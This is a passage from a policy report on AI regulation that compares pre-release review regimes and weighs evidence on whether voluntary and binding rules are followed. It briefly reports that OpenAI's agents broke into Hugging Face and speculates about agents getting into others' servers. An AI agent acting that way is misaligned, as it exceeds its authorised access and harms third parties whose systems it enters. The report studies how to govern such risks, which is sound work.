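None of these bills is likely to pass soon in its current form. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the odds of a vote. However, the president could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

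### Two choices any new law has to make

A law on frontier models needs a clear trigger. A limit on computing power is easy to apply, but De Mooy points out that developers can stay just under it, that better algorithms make any fixed limit less meaningful, and that later training that uses little compute can add capabilities without crossing it. A test of capabilities avoids these problems, but developers would find its result harder to predict. De Mooy recommends screening models with a published numerical threshold, then testing for dangerous capabilities. As in medical screening, the first test can be imprecise and still useful if a better one follows. The threshold would have to be low enough to catch small models that are unusually good at hacking.

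The law must also specify what happens when the review period ends without a decision. A medical device stays off the market until the FDA agrees. De Mooy wants the opposite rule for frontier models under the executive order. The developer could release the model when time runs out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons in writing. Developers could also appeal. This default release would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

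The better rule probably depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Releasing by default is defensible if the developer can still shut the model off when testers find a serious problem in week seven, but the case for making the developer wait for an answer is stronger if anyone can download the model.

The table compares the systems in force with the federal review under Executive Order 14409.

| | Executive Order 14409 | FDA, medical devices | EU, high-risk AI | China, public generative AI | US road vehicles | South Korea, high-impact AI |
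|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Software that counts as a medical device | Listed uses and some regulated products | Services that could influence or mobilize the public | Every new vehicle | Use in listed fields, such as health care or hiring |
| Tester | Government agencies | Maker; FDA reviews the evidence | Developer, or a notified body for some systems | Developer or a firm it hires; officials also test | Maker; NHTSA tests some cars after sale | Developer |
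| Standard | Classified benchmark | Equivalence to an existing product, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Legal requirements; developer sets the numbers | Fixed pass rates | Objective federal tests | General duties, no pass mark |
| Waiting time | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Review targets of 90 to 320 days | None fixed | None fixed; often months | None | None |
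| Power to refuse release | None in the order | Yes | Notified body can refuse a certificate; none for self-assessed systems | Yes, in effect | None before sale; recalls afterward | None before release |
| Duties after release | None in the order | Incident reports; new review of major changes outside an agreed plan | Monitoring plan, incident reports, new assessment after substantial changes | Regular updates to question banks, handling of complaints | Defect reports and free repairs | Risk management, human oversight and records |
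| Penalty | None | Seizure, court orders and some fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Suspension, and fines under other laws | About $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series | Up to 30 million won |

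## Whether voluntary and binding rules are followed, and what they achieve

A safety rule protects people only if someone carries it out, does it well and prevents harm by doing so. If a law required the hospital's silent run, busy staff might skip it or do it badly, for example by testing the alert on records the vendor had already used for training. Or they might do it well and find a year later that just as many patients still get treatment late. Researchers have mostly studied whether organizations carry out safety practices, because outsiders can see that most easily. They have less evidence on how well organizations do so and very little on whether the practices prevent harm.

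### What companies did about their 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

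Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. The average score for protecting model weights against theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The highest average, 92% for labeling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and all got full marks for having nothing to label. Those marks could be worth up to four of a company's 30 points.

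A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, though the company may have done the work without publishing it. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company that guards its weights well has reasons to keep the details private. But for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

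A company could also earn a point without doing good work. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments changed anything, because they had no scores from before the companies signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two months between signings are too short to explain much of that gap. They suspected that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

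### The latest independent rating

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals more with quality. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September were graded, and they received between a C+ and an F.

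The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding is firmer than the grades because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

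The grades depend more on judgment. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also could not verify what companies said about themselves, and only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. A secretive company may therefore get a worse grade than its internal practices deserve.

Things can still go wrong at a company with a relatively good grade. OpenAI had the best score for risk assessment because it tested broadly and used outside testers, but its agents broke into Hugging Face the next month.

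### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to have measured their long-term effects, but the US chemical industry has tried something similar. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of six safety and environmental codes that all members had to adopt.

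King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes an industry association's program much like the White House accord. The program's codes contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

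King and Lenox compared members of the program with other chemical companies and found no sign that membership made companies clean up faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. A program like this could work without penalties if executives were embarrassed to fall behind their peers, or if companies learned good methods from one another. But a dirty company could also join to look like a clean one, or adopt the codes on paper and do little else. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

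Later research was more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and, after accounting for companies' choice to join, found no reduction in pollution from taking part. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the program reduced accidents.

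A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, an AI developer will readily fix a fault that takes down its own servers, but will need more outside pressure to fix one that lets its agents get into someone else's servers.

In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory for members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at members' and other companies' facilities before and after the change, 1,136 facilities in all, and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to expect the accord's auditors to reduce harm just by being there.

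### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

Binding rules can also go unfollowed. By April 3, 2026, federal agencies had to put the minimum practices of M-25-21 in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers and published inventories varied widely:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them.
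- The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no independent review.
- The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.
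- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department reclassified some uses as not high-impact.
- The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories and did not respond.

The deadline led agencies to stop using some systems, a more direct effect than any of the studies of voluntary promises shows. But FedScoop could not calculate an overall compliance rate, and nobody independently checked the agencies' answers. A completed inventory field shows only that someone described a test, which may have been poor.

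Lack of time is a weak excuse for missing the deadline, since agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out. The memorandum doesn't fine agencies that miss the deadline, so an official who is short of staff can let it pass with little immediate consequence.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that about five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites and found audits from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13.

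This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, and others may have sent notices by email. An employer may also decide that its tool falls outside the law because a person gives other factors at least as much weight, and outsiders can't check that decision. A missing audit therefore proves neither compliance nor a violation, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

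Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, but a published audit that shows bias could lead to a discrimination case that costs far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined the quality of the 116 audits they could find by November 2024. The audits report an *impact ratio*, the share of a group that a tool selects or scores highly, divided by the share for the most successful group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In 53% of the audits, at least one group fell below that level. The law doesn't require employers to fix or stop using such a tool.

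Some audits revealed nothing about the tool. In one, the auditor used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Missing data was a more common problem, affecting at least 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90, which looks fine. But if another 40 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the tool selected only 45 of 140 Black applicants, or 32%, and the ratio is 0.64.

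Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption about each group, and 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else. The true figure is probably closer to 28%, but even that is too high for a reader to rely on a published ratio of 0.9.

The city did little to correct any of this. New York State's comptroller audited the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The state auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

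*Null Compliance* concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because they don't know which employers use the tools or what the tools did before the law.

### Recalls of medical AI

Compliance with FDA approval requirements is much better, because selling an unapproved device is illegal and hospitals can look up whether the FDA has authorized it. But the evidence behind some authorizations is weak. A 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* examined the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorization, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

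This suggests that testing on patients before release would catch some faults earlier, but the study doesn't prove it. Recalls range from minor software corrections to the removal of dangerous products. People also have more chances to notice faults in heavily used devices. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, possibly because more hospitals use their products.

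Recalls also don't measure how much harm the FDA prevented, because nobody can count the injuries that products it kept off the market would have caused. An absence of recalls could mean that the regulator authorized only perfect devices or that it never looked for faults.

### Which questions the evidence answers

| Rule | Did people carry it out? | Did they do it well? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
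| 2023 White House commitments | Partly; average of 53% on public evidence | Mostly unknown | Unknown |
| Developers' own safety policies in 2026 | Partly; several weakened their promises | Grades from C+ to F | Unknown |
| Responsible Care, chemical industry | By members' own account | No compulsory outside check before 2005 | Accidents fell; pollution did not |
| Federal deadline for high-impact AI | Some agencies did; no overall rate | Unknown | Unknown |
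| New York City's hiring-tool audits | 5% of employers posted one; real compliance rate unknown | Often not | Unknown |
| FDA authorization of AI devices | Yes, for most devices that need it | Evidence was often thin | Unknown; recalls count faults found |

The 53% for the White House commitments and the 5% for New York's law don't show that voluntary rules work better. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit to 16 famous companies that had all promised to take part. The New York figure comes from hundreds of ordinary employers, many of which may have had no duty to post anything.

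Evidence on harm is scarce partly because serious harm is rare. Suppose a new rule cuts serious AI incidents in the United States from 20 a year to 15. Chance alone can easily move a yearly count by four or five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 11 years of data from before the rule and another 11 from after it:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 + 15) ÷ (20 − 15)² ≈ 11

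The rule might also require companies to report incidents, in which case the official count could rise even as the true number fell. Lawmakers therefore have to decide on mandates without proof that they reduce harm, relying on arguments and weaker evidence.

### Developers who decline

The simplest argument for a mandate is that a voluntary rule doesn't bind anyone who refuses it. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) objects to the voluntary federal pre-release review on this ground, because the review covers developers that cooperate today but can't compel one that is reckless, answers to a foreign adversary or changes its mind.

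The weakened promises to pause are good evidence for the last of these dangers, and they also show why a well-meaning company might want a law. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, each did so on the condition that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. No company promised to go first, because it would lose ground to the others. A US law could solve this problem among US companies, but not between countries.

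Mandates also miss some of the organizations they are meant to cover, as defenders of voluntary rules can point out. New York's employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and some federal agencies moved their systems out of the high-impact category. A foreign developer that gives its model away may ignore both kinds of rule. A mandate therefore needs clear coverage and someone to check it. Voluntary rules wouldn't necessarily have worked better, since a company can leave a voluntary program without having to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

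### Immature tests

A mandate can also keep a bad test in use. New York's law passed in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and covers only race and sex. Nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only those two categories, although hiring tools can also disadvantage disabled people. The law's statistic, the impact ratio, is simple but still caused confusion. It can't exceed 1 if auditors compare every group with the most successful one, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1.

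The problem is worse for frontier models, because nobody has a reliable test for many of their dangers. Just Security concedes this but makes an exception for hacking. A model either can or can't exploit a given software weakness, so testers can agree on the result. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder to measure.

The hacking test is a good basis for a rule about hacking, although a more skillful tester might get a model that failed it to pass.

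Lawmakers can reduce the risk of outdated tests by putting the duty to test in the statute and leaving the details to an agency that must review them every year. But Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. New York's experience supports this, since its officials took about a year and a half, with two postponements, to write the final rules for a single kind of audit. Congress would therefore need to give the agency a faster way to replace outdated tests, or developers will spend money on passing tests that no longer measure anything useful.

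### What a delay costs

Pre-release testing can keep a good product from people who need it. If the sepsis alert works as promised, it finds 150 more cases in time each year than usual care. About 38 patients would therefore miss timely treatment during a three-month review.

But suppose the alert is bad and staff rely on it, so that they find only 550 cases in time instead of the usual 650. If nobody notices for a year, 100 patients get late treatment who would otherwise have had it on time. Let *p* be the chance that the alert works. A review that always gives the right answer saves more patients than it costs if

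(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 38

This is true if *p* is below about 73%, so the hospital should accept the delay unless it already has good reason to trust the product.

Good monitoring makes early release much easier to justify. With the hospital's CUSUM chart, staff would probably discover such a bad alert in about a month, after about eight extra late treatments. The delay is then worth accepting only if *p* is below about 18%, and few buyers would be that pessimistic about a product they had chosen.

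The calculation works only if the harm stops when someone turns the software off, so it doesn't apply to a downloadable model, which nobody can recall. It also overstates what customers lose when a frontier model is delayed. During a month's delay, they can usually keep using the previous model or a competitor's, so they lose only the new model's advantage over these.

### Failures that appear only in use

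Some people doubt that pre-release tests are worth the trouble because so many failures appear later, as the early recalls of medical devices show. Tests can also miss rare failures, which add up in a widely used service. By the rule of three, a chatbot that passes 3,000 realistic trials could still have 1,000 serious failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

This is a weak reason to drop tests, though a good reason not to rely on them alone. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, and any hospital could have found that fault by testing the model on old records before switching it on. Tests are good at catching common failures, but monitoring is needed to catch rare ones and drift.

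A law that requires only a test can even make things worse if companies treat passing as the end of their work. New York's law at least requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-up audits for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had for 2023.

### Staff and access

Opponents of mandates often say that regulators don't have enough experts to enforce them. The state audit in New York partly supports this. If all 17 possible problems were real, the city's reviewers caught one of them, or about 6%.

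However, the auditors blamed the city's procedures. Officials didn't use their workbook for enforcing the law or consult the city's technology office. These mistakes are easy to correct, and the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. WilmerHale and DLA Piper both sell compliance advice, which gives them some reason to stress the risk of enforcement. Nobody has yet repeated the state audit to find out whether the reviews have improved.

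Limited access to audits is harder to fix than staffing problems. City officials can review only the audits they find, because the law doesn't require employers to submit them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching websites for audits and found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers file every audit with the agency and that the agency publish them all in one place.

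The law could also require large employers that post nothing to file a short signed statement that they use no covered tool, or to explain why their tool falls outside the law. An inspector could then choose 50 statements at random and visit the employers that filed them. If 10% of all the statements were false, the chance that the sample included at least one false statement would be about 99% (1 − 0.90⁵⁰).

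### Informal pressure

Critics of the federal review for frontier models have argued that a government may influence developers privately even without a mandate. The Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

Informal pressure is hard to evaluate. Wang and colleagues could score companies against the 2023 commitments because the White House had published them, but outsiders cannot do the same for the 2026 framework while its text is secret. If a developer gives in to a private request, the public may never learn whether the request was sensible.

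Officials can reply that a dangerous model could cause harm before Congress passes a law, and that a quiet phone call can solve a problem in a day. That is a reasonable argument for emergency powers. A statute could let officials act the same day, provided they gave written reasons and a judge reviewed the order within two weeks. This would keep most of the speed and leave a record for others to examine.

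### Mixed designs

Lawmakers can choose rules ranging from voluntary commitments to mandatory licenses, depending on how dangerous a system is and how easily someone can undo a mistake.

A *duty to test and publish* lets the company decide whether to release a system but makes it disclose the test results. It would suit the hiring tool, the sepsis alert in countries that don't treat it as a medical device, and the insurer's chatbot. New York's law has this design, and its failures suggest adding a public register of all audits, a version number for each tool, limits on missing data, and signed statements from employers who claim to be exempt. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for voluntary commitments, with each company reporting after six months on what it did. Publication works best where customers or courts will act on bad results. It does little for an applicant who needs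 a job too much to avoid an employer with a biased tool.

*Approval above a threshold* requires permission only for the most dangerous systems. Suppose developers release 100 frontier models a year, of which five are dangerously good at hacking. A quick screening test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. The regulator would then review about 14 models a year in depth instead of all 100. The test would miss about one dangerous model every two years, so the law should let the regulator call a model back for review later. Just Security describes the government's classified hacking benchmark as the foundation for such a system. The regulator would also need the power to refuse a release, and developers would need a way to appeal.

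*Conditional release* lets a company release a system on a small scale at first if it monitors the system and reports the results. A regulator might let an insurer's automated claims agent handle 5% of claims, with no payment above $500, for six months. The permission would then expire unless the insurer had filed its error rates and a person had checked a random sample of claims. California's permits for driverless cars work somewhat like this.

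The expiry date is important because a company has a reason to finish the work on time if its permission ends automatically. The FDA can approve some drugs early on condition that the maker completes another trial, and some makers have taken years over those trials while still selling the drug. Congress tightened the rules in 2022. Conditional release is unsuitable for downloadable models.

Lawmakers could also make it easier to learn whether a rule works. If New York City had randomly assigned half of its large employers to start audits in 2023 and the other half in 2024, researchers could have compared hiring at the two groups during the first year. The city postponed its law twice anyway, so a staggered start would have had little downside.
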